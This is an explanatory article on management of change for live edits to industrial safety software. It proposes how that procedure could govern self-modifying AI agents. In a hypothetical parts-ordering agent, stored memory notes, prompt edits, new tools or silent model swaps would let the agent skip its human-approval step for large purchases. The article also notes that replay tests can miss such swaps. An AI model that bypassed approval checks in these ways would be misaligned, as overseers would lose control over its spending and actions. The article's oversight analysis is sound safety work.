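# Management of change for live edits to safety-critical control software, and its application to self-modifying AI

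## Industrial controllers, safety systems and AI systems that alter themselves

Management of change (MOC) is a written procedure by which a company describes, analyzes, approves, carries out, tests and records a proposed change to a hazardous plant. Chemical plants, refineries and pipelines apply it to pipework, operating procedures and the programs in their controllers. The programs are a special case because engineers can change many of them through a live edit, or online change, which takes effect while the controller keeps running the process. Engineers make live edits mostly for practical reasons. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, operators often cannot stop a continuous process without losing production, and they have to plan outages days or weeks ahead.

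Some AI systems now alter the instructions, code or learned numbers that determine their later behavior, but no procedure for managing those changes has become standard. The process industries have had such a procedure, called management of change, for decades, along with a record of the accidents that followed when people skipped it or did it badly. It is therefore a reasonable model to consider for AI, but whether it fits depends on how controllers, safety systems and AI agents work.

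### The controller's cycle

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that repeatedly reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs. For example, a PLC might keep the pressure in a vessel at 10 bar by adjusting the valve that feeds gas into it. If a transmitter on the vessel reports 10.4 bar, the PLC reads that value, its program compares it with the 10-bar set point and calculates a slightly more closed valve position, and the PLC sends that position to the valve. Each pass takes a matter of milliseconds, the unit used in Packt's *Understanding the PLC scan cycle*.

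The details vary by manufacturer. Rockwell Automation's *Execution Rules* describes a device that scans its inputs, runs the program, handles network messages, updates its outputs, saves the values it has to retain, and sleeps until the next cycle is due. *Cyclic Program Execution in the S7-200 PLC* describes Siemens controllers that copy the inputs into a table, run the program on that copy, and transfer a second table to the physical outputs at the end. The program therefore works from the input values read at the start of each pass. If the pressure jumps just after the reading, the program receives the new value on the next pass.

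The length of a pass depends on the size of the program, so an edit to one part of the program can disrupt another. A Rockwell controller that overruns its allotted cycle time finishes the pass, but it sets an overrun flag and no longer runs in real time. An engineer who adds a long calculation for other equipment can therefore slow the vessel's pressure control without changing any of its code. Retained values can also cause harm, because a timer or counter may carry its old value into the new program, which then starts from a state its author did not anticipate.

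### Control system and safety system

The PLC that holds the vessel at 10 bar belongs to the basic process control system, the controllers that run a plant in normal operation. If the PLC fails with the feed valve open, the pressure climbs. Suppose the vessel may burst above 16 bar. Its owner therefore fits a second transmitter, controller and valve. When the pressure passes 14 bar, the second controller closes the second valve and the feed stops. These devices form a safety instrumented system (SIS), a set of sensors, logic and valves or switches that brings the process to a safe state when it passes a limit. The high-pressure shutdown is one safety instrumented function, and a single SIS may carry out many.

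The international standard for such systems is IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Its first part, IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), defines the basic process control system as one that makes the process operate as desired but performs no safety instrumented function. The earlier edition, which India adopted word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009), requires designers to keep an ordinary control system separate and independent enough that it cannot compromise the SIS. If the vessel had only one pressure transmitter and it stuck at 9 bar, the control system would open the feed valve to raise the pressure, and the shutdown system would not detect the rise. Designers therefore may not share a device between the two systems if its failure would both cause the emergency and impair the response, unless an analysis confirms that the overall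 risk is acceptable.

NIST describes older safety systems as stand-alone and physically cut off from the rest of the control network, whereas some newer products combine control and safety functions, sometimes in a single device. The safety part must still comply with IEC 61511, but people now have to demonstrate the independence that an air gap used to provide.

An editing mistake is also harder to notice in the shutdown system than in the control system. If an engineer gets the 10-bar control logic wrong, the pressure wanders and an operator probably notices within the hour. The vessel runs exactly as before when the mistake is in the 14-bar shutdown logic, so it stays hidden until somebody tests the function or the pressure passes 14 bar.

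### How reliable the shutdown has to be

Engineers grade a safety function by its safety integrity level (SIL), one of four bands for how reliably the function must work. For a function that acts only on demand, like the vessel's shutdown, the measure is the average probability that it fails when needed. The risk reduction factor is the inverse of that probability. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives the bands as follows.

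| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The Bureau of Indian Standards text limits the risk reduction factor for an ordinary control system used as a layer of protection to less than 10, which is below SIL 1. It also requires analysts to assume a dangerous failure rate of at least 10⁻⁵ per hour for such a system.

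A year has 8,760 hours, so at 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour the vessel's control system may fail dangerously 10⁻⁵ × 8,760 = 0.0876 times a year, or about once in eleven years. Assume that every such failure would burst the vessel without a shutdown, that there is no relief valve, and that the owner will tolerate one burst in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 a year. The shutdown must then reduce the risk by a factor of 0.0876 / 0.0001 = 876, so it can fail on no more than 1 demand in 876, a probability of about 0.0011. That falls near the strict end of SIL 2. Specifying SIL 2 would not be enough, because a shutdown that fails on 1 demand in 200 is also SIL 2 and would let the vessel burst more than four times as often as the owner accepts. IEC (2003), the guidance part of the standard, also arrives at a SIL 2 function in an example with a pressurized vessel.

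Suppose an engineer disables the shutdown for ten hours to edit its program. Using the same numbers, the chance that the control system fails dangerously in those ten hours is 10 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.0001, the owner's entire allowance for the year. If the edit leaves the shutdown not working and nobody finds out until the next annual test, the chance of a burst in the meantime goes back to about one in eleven.

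The arithmetic cannot give the probability that an edit contains a mistake. The standard separates random hardware failures, such as a transmitter breaking down, from systematic failures, such as errors in a program. People can predict the rates of random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy, but they have no such statistics for systematic failures, because the events that lead to them are hard to predict. The process industries therefore rely mainly on procedure to manage changes.

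### Where management of change came from

On 1 June 1974 an explosion destroyed the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough in England, killing 28 people on the site and injuring 36. Two months earlier, staff had found a crack in one of six linked reactors, which held cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, at 155 °C. They removed the reactor and bridged the gap with a bent 20-inch pipe between two flexible bellows. According to the court of inquiry's report, *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), staff had checked that the pipe could hold the pressure if it were straight. Nobody calculated the forces on the bent assembly, where the pressure pushed on the bellows with about 38 tonnes of force, and nobody consulted the bellows maker's guide, which warned against this arrangement. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor, and the post of works engineer was vacant.

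Staff tested the assembly for leaks at 9 kg/cm², slightly above the working pressure of 8.8 but well short of the 11 at which the safety valves would open, and found none. It then ran for two months. The court concluded that the company had introduced into a sound plant "a modification which destroyed its integrity", and recommended that companies design, build, test and maintain modifications to the same standards as the original plant. HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a summary by the British safety regulator, leaves open the possibility that a fire on a nearby 8-inch pipe came before the assembly's failure. The court had examined that theory at length and rejected it. HSE nonetheless lists a modification made without full assessment among the failings.

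Staff had made another unexamined change before the bypass. They sprayed cooling water on the reactor to deal with a small leak, and nitrates in the water caused the crack. In *Flixborough 50 Years On*, the chemical engineer Mundy uses this to argue that people must recognize a change before they can manage it. He doubts that a review would have caught the danger unless both a chemist and a corrosion specialist had taken part. MOC was not widely appreciated in 1974.

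Management of change became law in the United States after further disasters, among them Bhopal in 1984 and the Phillips 66 explosion of 1989, which killed 24. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) proposed a rule in July 1990 that already included management of change. Four months later Congress amended the Clean Air Act and required the rule to include written procedures for managing change. The final rule, OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), took effect on 26 May 1992. Industry advisers had urged OSHA to regulate how companies manage hazards and to avoid detailed equipment specifications, which they thought would stop technology from advancing. That choice is part of the rule's appeal as a model for AI, where any list of approved designs would be out of date within months.

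IEC 61511 followed in 2003 with a chapter on modifying an SIS. The foreword to its 2016 edition lists a new management of change requirement among the main technical revisions. As far as IEC's catalogue shows, the 2016 edition with its 2017 amendment is still current, since both are in the complete set that IEC (2026) put on sale in February 2026. A third edition of the parent standard, IEC 61508, should appear in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. Where a government has its own process safety rules, those take precedence over the IEC standard.

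### What an AI system can alter

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next fragment is. The result depends on the network's weights, which may be many billions of numbers. A training program sets them by repeatedly comparing the model's output with the desired output and slightly adjusting the weights to reduce the error. Fine-tuning trains the model further, usually on a smaller and more selective set of examples. An engineer can open the vessel's safety program and point to the line that closes the valve at 14 bar, but the weights contain no such line.

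A model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent through its scaffold, which is the code, instructions, tools and stored memory around it. The scaffold code gives the model its instructions, the notes from earlier work and the result of the last action, carries out whatever command the model writes, and repeats. The vessel's PLC runs a similar read, compute and write cycle, but it writes to valves, and changes to its program come separately, from an engineering workstation. An agent with permission to write files can use its ordinary outputs to change what it will read in the next cycle.

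A self-modifying AI is a system whose own actions alter the weights or scaffold that determine its later behavior or that of its successors. A system that proposes its own changes counts even if it waits for a person to approve them, but a model that a company fine-tunes in the usual way does not. A self-modifying AI can alter four things, which differ considerably in how closely they resemble a controller's program.

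**Memory and instructions.** Anthropic released a memory tool in September 2025 that lets its model Claude create, edit and delete files that it can consult in later conversations. A stored note in plain English can concern anything, including which checks to skip, even if it looks as harmless as a set point, which an operator can only raise or lower.

**Scaffold code.** The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 is a coding agent that rewrites its own program and keeps the versions that score well on programming tests. This comes closest to a PLC edit because a reviewer can compare the old and new text. But most agent scaffolds are written in general-purpose languages, and IEC's rules for application programs cover only fixed or deliberately restricted languages, in which engineers set parameters or combine ready-made functions. IEC refers anyone who uses a general-purpose language to the parent standard.

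In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a model changed its own weights by writing training examples and then being fine-tuned on them. Comparing the weights before and after gives a very long list of small numerical differences, and researchers cannot reliably tell from that list what the model will now do differently.

An AI system can alter the training of its successor. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, had sped up a key calculation in Gemini's training, which cut training time by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve itself did not change. Any side effect would appear in a different model, mixed with the effects of everything else the developers had changed by then.

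### The argument in seven premises

An AI developer could easily copy the forms and signatures of MOC, but they would protect people only if the changes they cover meet certain conditions. The argument for applying MOC to self-modifying AI therefore needs seven premises. If all seven hold for a kind of self-modification, the plant procedure can govern it with little alteration. If any of them fails, developers need a substitute for the missing part or a reason to forbid that kind of change.

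1. People can recognize a change as one, which nobody at Flixborough did with the cooling water.
2. They can analyze its effects beforehand.
3. The change can take effect without loss of protection, even if the system keeps running throughout.
4. No change takes effect without authority, and the system cannot grant that authority to itself.
5. Tests can show that nothing else changed.
6. Changes do not add up unnoticed, and people can reverse them.
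7. Approval can keep pace with the rate at which the system produces changes.

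## What counts as a change

OSHA's process safety rule, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires US employers to have written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities. It exempts a replacement in kind, which it defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". For example, a technician can swap the transmitter that feeds the vessel's shutdown for another that meets the specification without an MOC.

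A replacement in kind is exempt from management of change. The definition compares the new part with the specification, not with the old part, so the exemption is safe only to the extent that the specification is complete. Suppose the specification gives a transmitter's range as 0 to 25 bar and also fixes its accuracy and the grade of steel. Another maker's transmitter that meets all three requirements is a replacement in kind, even if it takes two seconds to register a pressure rise that the old one registered at once, because the specification omits response time. The shutdown now acts two seconds later, and nobody has had a reason to check for the delay.

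OSHA therefore requires employers to compile design information before they analyze a plant's hazards. This information must include materials of construction, piping and instrument diagrams, the design basis of relief systems, safety systems such as interlocks, and the safe upper and lower limits for temperature, pressure, flow or composition. A plant without it cannot really use the exemption, because there would be no specification for a new part to meet.

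OSHA lists "computer program revisions and changes in alarms and interlocks" among changes to equipment, but only in a non-mandatory appendix; the rule itself doesn't mention computer programs. Even so, an employer would struggle to argue that a new shutdown program leaves the equipment unchanged. The appendix also distinguishes operating a plant from changing it. If the vessel's safe limits are 8 and 12 bar, an operator may move the set point from 10 bar to 9.8 without approval, but running the vessel at 12.5 requires review and approval. For a minor and well-understood change, OSHA accepts that a checklist reviewed by an authorized person may be enough.

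### Who decides, and on what record

OSHA (2006) told a consultant to ammonia refrigeration plants that a plant need not keep a file to prove to an inspector that a new part was a replacement in kind, because replacements in kind do not require an MOC. The plant must still keep information on all its component parts, original or replacement. OSHA reasoned that staff turn over, and engineers who arrive later need to know the original design, its intent and every subsequent change to judge the next one. The plant must therefore keep records of changes to chemicals or equipment with the design information for the life of the process.

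This leaves a gap in the first premise, that people can recognize when something is a change. In the consultant's scenario, a maintenance manager decides that the part is a replacement in kind. If the manager is wrong, there is no analysis, approval or change record in which a colleague might notice the mistake. An inspector would have to find it by comparing the parts list with the specification.

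Cuts in staff or budget can also count as changes. Fairfax (2009), in *Management of Organizational Change*, a memorandum from OSHA's director of enforcement to its regional offices, explained that such cuts need MOC when they affect a covered process. If a plant reduces the number of operators, those who remain may be unable to follow the existing procedures. If it cuts the maintenance budget, it may have to test equipment less often. Reorganizing corporate staff who have no role in operations or maintenance does not count. Fairfax added no new type of change to the rule, since these decisions matter only if they affect procedures, equipment or the other listed items. If the vessel's owner saves money by testing the shutdown every two years instead of annually, a hidden fault can last twice as long, even though nobody has touched the controller.

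### Six cases on a controller

The table applies OSHA's definition and appendix to the vessel. The answers for the alarm and the timer come directly from the appendix, and the others are inferences from the definition. Firmware is the manufacturer's own software inside a device. Forcing a signal means fixing the value a program receives or sends, whatever the real device is doing.

| Alteration | Is it a change? | Reason |
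|---|---|---|
| Identical spare input card | No | It meets the specification, provided that its firmware and settings also match. |
| Firmware update | Yes, unless the specification already allows the new version | The software that runs the program is different, which can affect timing or the response to faults. |
| Alarm limit raised from 12 bar to 13 | Yes | Operators have one bar less in which to act before the shutdown at 14. |
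| Shutdown timer raised from 2 seconds to 5 | Yes | It is a program revision, and the pressure can rise for three seconds longer. |
| Pressure signal forced to 10 bar | Yes, even for an hour | The shutdown program cannot respond to a real pressure of 14. |
| Program recompiled without edits | Yes, until somebody shows that the result is the same | A newer compiler can turn the same text into different machine instructions, and loading them may reset retained values. |

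An engineer who compared only the program's text before and after would miss the firmware update, the forced signal and the recompilation. A technician who installs the spare card as a like-for-like swap may unknowingly change the firmware, because two cards with the same part number can carry different versions.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft put the number at 8.5 million, less than 1 percent of all Windows devices (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*). CrowdStrike had two routes for updates and sent this one through the route with less testing.

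CrowdStrike's product includes a sensor, a program that runs partly in the core of Windows and watches for attacks. The company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes how new sensor code went through automated and manual tests, then to the company's own machines, then to early adopters. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection rules followed a faster route because attackers change their methods quickly. A program called the Content Validator checked the rules, and CrowdStrike released them without a staged rollout or an option for customers to delay them. The company classed these rules as configuration data, "not code or a kernel driver".

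CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch in the sensor that the company released in February 2024. The definition of a new type of rule listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The company's tests and its first four rules of this type all had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required the sensor to compare the value in that field. The Content Validator checked it as if the sensor supplied 21 values, and passed it. The sensors then tried to read the missing value, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes.

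In OSHA's terms, the validator had treated the new rule as a replacement in kind. The rule satisfied the specification, which called for 21 fields, but the specification did not match the sensor as built. Treating the rules as code might not have exposed the mismatch, which was in code that had already passed the company's full process. But the July update would have gone to a small group of machines first, where the crashes would have been obvious. CrowdStrike's corrections included testing every new rule, staging the rollout and giving customers more control.

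In September 2024 a CrowdStrike executive, Meyers, told Congress that "the configuration now is being treated as code", Cybersecurity Dive reported. According to Government Technology, the company sends 10 to 12 content updates on an average day, and Meyers did not believe it was the industry standard to give them the same safeguards as code.

### Five alterations to an AI agent

Suppose the plant uses an AI agent to order spare parts. Its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives it before any task) requires it to ask a person before spending more than $5,000. Any of the following could stop it from asking.

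- The agent stores a note that the supervisor approves all valve orders, and reads the note before later orders.
- An engineer, or the agent itself, shortens the system prompt and drops the sentence about spending.
- The agent gains a tool for ordering through a supplier's website, where nothing checks the amount.
- The developer fine-tunes the model on past orders, most of which went through without a question.
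- The model's provider puts a new model behind the old name without telling anyone, and the new one reads the instruction more loosely.

A PLC engineer would recognize the prompt edit as a program revision. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for managing the risks of AI agents, likewise counts any edit to a system prompt as a change to the model, which must go through validation. One reason for such strictness is that small variations in wording can lead an agent to take a different course of action, as *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) notes in a catalogue of mistakes in coding agents' instruction files. The catalogue also includes files that a coding agent generated with a setup command and nobody reviewed afterwards. The agent's first draft became its permanent configuration, so it had in effect written its own instructions without anybody treating that as a change.

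New tools are easier to overlook. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email, files or payments. Its reach also grows if the operator of a tool server changes what the tools offer, even if the agent's developer deploys no new code. The paper recommends a new approval whenever a tool is added or its interface changes.

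Stored memory is the hardest case to classify, because an agent writes it during ordinary work. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (2026) proposes that a change to an agent's governed configuration should create a new, permanent revision, but a change in its running state should not. This resembles OSHA's distinction between changing a plant and operating it within limits. But a note in memory, unlike a set point, has no safe range. If the developer classifies memory as running state, the note about valve orders would go unreviewed for much the same reason that CrowdStrike's detection rules did.

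### Why a new model does not qualify as a replacement in kind

A provider can specify a model's interface, meaning its name, the format of requests and the length of text it accepts. A new model that meets this specification will fit into the agent, just as a transmitter with the right thread fits the vessel. But meeting the specification doesn't guarantee that the agent will still ask before spending $6,000, and nobody can tell whether it will by inspecting the weights.

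Randomness adds to the difficulty. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of ways to identify agents, notes that the same prompt may lead to materially different actions from one run to the next, and concludes that behavior cannot identify an agent. Randomness alone would not rule out a specification, though, because a safety integrity level is itself a probability. A developer could require the agent to ask in at least 999 of every 1,000 orders above the limit.

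The harder problem is to specify which 1,000 orders. A pressure transmitter has one input, and a range of 0 to 25 bar covers every value it has to measure. The agent's input is text of any kind, including suppliers' emails and its own notes. A tester can measure how often the agent asks on a sample of orders, but the result holds only for similar orders. CrowdStrike's tests missed the fault for this reason, even though they had only 21 fields to cover. Some developers publish documents on how they want their models to behave, but nobody can yet certify a replacement model against these documents as a technician certifies a transmitter.

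Test results for the old model can't be assumed to hold for its replacement. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a trading agent whose permission to trade live rests on an evaluation of one particular model. If an untested model replaces that one, the evaluation may no longer apply, however sound it was. The only clear replacement in kind for a model is an exact copy of its weights running on the same software with the same settings.

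A developer can reduce how much depends on the model. For example, if the payment system refuses any order above $5,000 without a person's signature, ordinary code enforces that limit, and the developer can specify and test it regardless of which model is used. Separating a plant's safety system from its control system works the same way. This approach covers only the dangers that someone has thought to build a check for.

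### Fingerprints of the whole configuration

When there is no specification for an alteration to satisfy, a developer can treat every alteration as a change and detect alterations automatically. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. Changing even one character of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. When a person approves an agent, the developer records a fingerprint of its configuration. Before the agent acts, software recomputes the fingerprint and compares it with the recorded one. If they differ, the agent's permissions lapse until a person authorizes it again.

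Surapani and colleagues suggest this as one direction for self-modifying agents, with a fingerprint that covers the system prompt, model identifier, tool list and memory. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, built a version for tools in which the basic check of an agent's certificate takes 97 microseconds, so computing time is hardly an obstacle. *Anumati* (2026), a scheme in which agents record their consent to a service's policies, uses a fingerprint of the model identifier, tools, system prompt and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. The three designs would detect different changes to the agent that orders parts.

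| Alteration | Zhou | *Anumati* | Surapani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | No | No | Yes |
| Edited system prompt | No | Yes | Yes |
| New tool | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tune under a new model name | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New model under the old name | Only by a separate check | No | No |

Zhou excludes memory on principle. Tools determine which actions are possible and seldom change, whereas memory and conversation influence which of those actions the agent chooses and change constantly. Zhou also notes that a model receives tool definitions and conversation as the same kind of text. This weakens the case for excluding memory, since a note that switches off the spending question can do as much damage as a new tool.

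The last row shows a limit on what an outsider can detect. When a model runs on its provider's computers, the developer can fingerprint its name and version but not its weights. Zhou's scheme has the same problem with closed-source tools, for which it uses only the public description. To catch a substituted model, Zhou proposes replaying recorded inputs and comparing the outputs. A substitute that gives a noticeably different answer on a fraction ε of inputs passes n replays with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the tester accepts a 5 percent risk of missing the substitution, n passes show that ε is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3 percent after 100 replays and 0.3 percent after 1,000. The bound applies only to inputs like the recorded ones, so a substitute that behaves differently only on orders above $5,000 would pass any number of replays of smaller orders. The method also requires models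 that give nearly the same output each time they receive the same input, and Zhou found that consistency varied by a factor of 5.8 across nine models.

Even a complete fingerprint doesn't show whether a change matters. Correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt produces a new fingerprint, just as deleting the spending rule does. Surapani and colleagues acknowledge that natural-language content "must be hashed meaningfully", but an ordinary hash function does not measure differences in meaning. *Anumati* lets the service that the agent uses decide which changes require new consent. A financial service might require it after any change, and a low-stakes one only after a new version. Under the stricter setting, with memory included in the fingerprint, the parts agent would need a person's authorization every time it wrote a note.

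Reviewers can learn more from comparing the old and new configurations. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes reviews that list the differences in an agent's permissions, tools, memory access and approval policies, which at least shows a person what to think about. It also describes a company system that records each prompt version with its approval and deployment time, but cautions that such records do not prove that anyone validated each change.

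Shajari argues that whether a change matters depends on how it relates to the evidence behind the agent's permissions, so its size is a poor guide. The proposed system records which test results support each permission and which conditions those results assume. When something changes, the system rechecks only the permissions connected to it. The change may be outside the agent. For example, if Shajari's trading agent passed its tests in calm markets, it can lose its permission to trade live after a market crash, even though its fingerprint has not changed. Under Fairfax's memorandum, a budget cut similarly counts as a change when it affects the process.

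Shajari's proposal comes closest of those here to separating the changes that matter from those that do not, a judgment that EU law also requires with its category of "substantial modification". So far Shajari has tested it only on simulated trading, and does not present it as a general detector of unknown changes. The map contains only the connections somebody has thought to enter, and at Flixborough nobody had recognised the connection between the cooling water and the reactor's steel.

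## What must be settled before a change is made

The second premise of the argument for applying MOC to AI is that once staff have recognized a change, they must work out what it will do. OSHA requires employers to address five considerations before any change: its technical basis, its impact on safety and health, any modifications to operating procedures, the time period it needs, and the requirements for authorizing it.

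For example, a timer in the vessel's shutdown program makes the controller wait until the pressure reading has stayed above 14 bar for 2 seconds before it closes the valve. This prevents a momentary blip from stopping production. But when a nearby motor starts, electrical noise pushes the reading above 14 bar for up to 8 seconds, and this has shut the vessel down unnecessarily three times this year. An engineer proposes to raise the delay to 10 seconds, which means changing one number in the program.

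The technical basis is the reason to expect the change to work. Ten seconds is longer than the longest burst of noise, so the proposal would probably end the false shutdowns. A reviewer might still ask why the engineer wants to change the shutdown when the fault is in the wiring. Shielding the transmitter's cable could remove the noise without changing the timer.

### The effect of a longer delay

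Assessing the impact on safety requires calculating how long the safety function has to act. In the worst case, the control system fails with the feed valve fully open. Suppose the pressure then climbs from 10 bar at 0.25 bar per second. It passes 14 bar after 16 seconds and reaches 16 bar after 24 seconds. Above 16 bar, the vessel may burst. Those 24 seconds are the process safety time, a term IEC 61511 first defined in its 2016 edition. According to Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017), it runs from the failure to the hazardous event that would follow if the safety function did nothing. The function has to detect the failure and finish its action within that time.

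Besides the delay, the shutdown needs 0.6 seconds for the transmitter and controller to respond and 2 seconds for the valve to close. Assume that the pressure keeps rising at the full rate until the valve has closed. Then:

peak pressure = trip pressure + rise rate × (delay + 2.6 seconds)

The owner wants half a bar in reserve for measurement errors, so the peak may not exceed 15.5 bar.

| Delay | Valve closed, counted from the failure | Peak pressure | Result |
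|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 20.6 seconds | 15.15 bar | Acceptable |
| 3 seconds | 21.6 seconds | 15.40 bar | Acceptable |
| 5 seconds | 23.6 seconds | 15.90 bar | Over the owner's limit |
| 10 seconds | 28.6 seconds | 17.15 bar | The vessel may burst |

With the proposed delay, the valve would close 4.6 seconds after the vessel reached 16 bar. The longest acceptable delay is (15.5 − 14) / 0.25 − 2.6 = 3.4 seconds, which is too short to outlast the noise. The reviewer rejects the proposal.

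It is easy to get this calculation wrong by comparing the shutdown's 12.6 seconds with the full process safety time of 24 seconds, when 16 of those 24 seconds pass before the pressure exceeds 14 bar. Some project teams never do the calculation. Keswick (2019), in *Safety Instrumented System Functional Safety Assessment Experiences*, lists faults that an independent assessor found on projects, including a process safety time that nobody had fully defined and a response time that the project team had "assumed" to be sufficient.

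The problem would not show up in the reliability figures either. The transmitter, controller and valve are as reliable as before, so the shutdown's calculated failure rate is still only about 1 demand in 900. In the worst case, though, it would now close the valve too late every time. If every failure of the control system is of this kind, the vessel would burst as often as it would with no shutdown, about once in eleven years.

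A longer delay also creates a new way for the shutdown to fail. This kind of timer restarts whenever the reading drops back below 14 bar, so if the pressure swings above and below 14 bar every few seconds, the valve may never close. The formula for the peak doesn't cover that case, so an analyst has to think of it.

The engineer could make a 10-second delay acceptable by slowing the pressure rise. For example, fitting a plate with a small hole into the feed line might limit the rise to 0.1 bar per second. The worst-case peak would then be 14 + 0.1 × 12.6 = 15.26 bar. To handle the swings, the program could restart the timer only when the reading falls below 13.5 bar. A reviewer could approve this version, although the plate is a further change with its own hazards, since it could clog or wear.

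### From approval to start-up

The three other considerations are operating procedures, the time period of the change, and authorization. Suppose the operating procedure tells staff to shut the feed by hand if the valve hasn't closed within 6 seconds of the pressure passing 14 bar. With the longer delay they would do this on every real demand, so the procedure needs a new figure. The delay might be permanent, or it might last only until an electrician shields the cable, in which case it needs an end date. OSHA leaves the employer to decide who must approve which changes.

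Employees and contractors whose work the change affects must be told about it and trained in it before the affected part of the process starts up. At the vessel, this includes the contractors who clean the feed line. They need to know that the plate protects the vessel and is not an obstruction.

The employer must also update the plant's safety information and operating procedures if the change affects them. If nobody records why the plate is there, an engineer who wants more flow may remove it five years later, thinking it is ordinary pipework. The worst-case peak pressure would then return to 17.15 bar, even though nobody had changed the shutdown.

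A modification significant enough to change the safety information also requires a pre-startup safety review. Before hazardous chemicals enter the process, the employer must confirm that the equipment matches its design specification, adequate procedures are in place, the change has met the MOC requirements, and operators have completed their training. For the vessel, someone would measure the hole in the plate and check that the timer is set to 10 seconds. During a live edit, the chemicals are already in the vessel, so these checks can't be done before they enter.

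OSHA does not specify in its MOC paragraph how to analyze the impact of a change. For a full process hazard analysis, it names acceptable methods and requires a team that includes at least one employee with experience of the process. It sets neither requirement for a change, so an employer could arguably comply with a one-paragraph analysis written by one engineer.

### Clause 17 of IEC 61511

Clause 17 of the IEC standard has stricter rules for changes to an SIS. The 2003 text requires a company to have a procedure for authorizing and controlling changes before it modifies an SIS. The procedure must include a clear way to identify and request the work, and to identify the hazards it may affect. An impact analysis then determines how the change would affect functional safety, the part of a plant's safety that depends on its protective systems working correctly. Work may not begin without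 proper authorization, and only qualified, properly trained people may do it.

*Should Functional Safety impact assessments be undertaken when changing a SIS?*, by the control-system manufacturer ABB, argues that even a change that looks harmless needs an impact analysis, because only the analysis can show whether it is harmless. Engineers are often tempted to skip the analysis for such changes. ABB gives the example of new colors and alarms on an operator's screen, which engineers usually treat as unrelated to safety. If the new display slows an operator's response to a critical alarm, the plant loses some of the risk reduction that its designers had credited to that alarm. ABB recommends that a competent person or team write the analysis and that another competent person, independent of them, approve it.

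If the analysis shows that a change will affect safety, the company must go back to the first phase of the safety life cycle that the change affects. The life cycle begins with a hazard and risk assessment. The company then allocates safety functions to layers of protection, writes the requirements for the SIS, designs and builds it, installs and validates it, and operates it. If the engineer only lengthens the delay, the work restarts at the written requirements, which contain the response time, and the design and testing must be repeated. Adding the plate means returning to the hazard assessment, because the plate changes how fast the pressure can rise and can itself fail. The version a reviewer could approve therefore takes more work than the one-number edit the engineer first proposed.

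Clause 17 also lists the records to keep. For the approved version they might look like this.

| Record | Entry for the vessel |
|---|---|
| Description | Delay raised from 2 to 10 seconds; timer restarts only below 13.5 bar; plate added to the feed line |
| Reason | Electrical noise caused three false shutdowns |
| Hazards that the change may affect | Bursting from overpressure; clogging or wear of the plate |
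| Impact analysis | Worst-case peak of 15.26 bar against a limit of 15.5 |
| Approvals | The reviewer's and plant manager's signatures, with dates |
| Tests of the change | A simulated reading above 14 bar closes the valve within 12.6 seconds; the measured flow through the plate matches the calculation |
| Configuration history | Program version 7 replaces version 6 |
| Tests that unmodified parts still work | The low-level shutdown in the same controller still acts at its limit |

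Any change to the program's logic requires a full proof test of the whole function, from transmitter to valve. However, IEC allows a partial test if an appropriate review accompanies it.

### Existing systems that change piece by piece

Existing safety systems tend to change piece by piece, and companies needed clearer rules for handling this, according to IEC's 2020 technical report on the second edition of IEC 61511. That edition, published in 2016, therefore made impact analysis and functional safety assessment part of change management, including for changes outside the SIS that alter what it has to do. A functional safety assessment is a judgment of whether each safety function achieves the safety it should. Keswick says a senior competent person who took no part in the work must lead the assessment. Bratt (2015), a member of the standard's committee, says in the presentation *Changes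 in IEC 61511 edition 2* that the assessor of a modification has to consider the impact analysis.

Suppose the plant fits a larger feed valve, which raises the worst-case pressure rise from 0.25 to 0.3 bar per second. With the original 2-second delay, the peak is 14 + 0.3 × 4.6 = 15.38 bar, which is acceptable. Separately, an engineer raises the delay to 3 seconds and, using the original rise rate, calculates an acceptable peak of 15.40 bar. Each analysis is correct if only that change is made, but with both in place the peak is 14 + 0.3 × 5.6 = 15.68 bar, which exceeds the owner's limit.

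The feed valve belongs to the ordinary control system. In 2003, IEC dealt with changes to that system only in a note, which advised companies to check whether a change would make demands on the SIS more frequent or different in kind. Since 2016, companies' MOC procedures have had to identify any change that affects the requirements on the SIS. Primatech gives redesigning a control system and changing staffing as examples.

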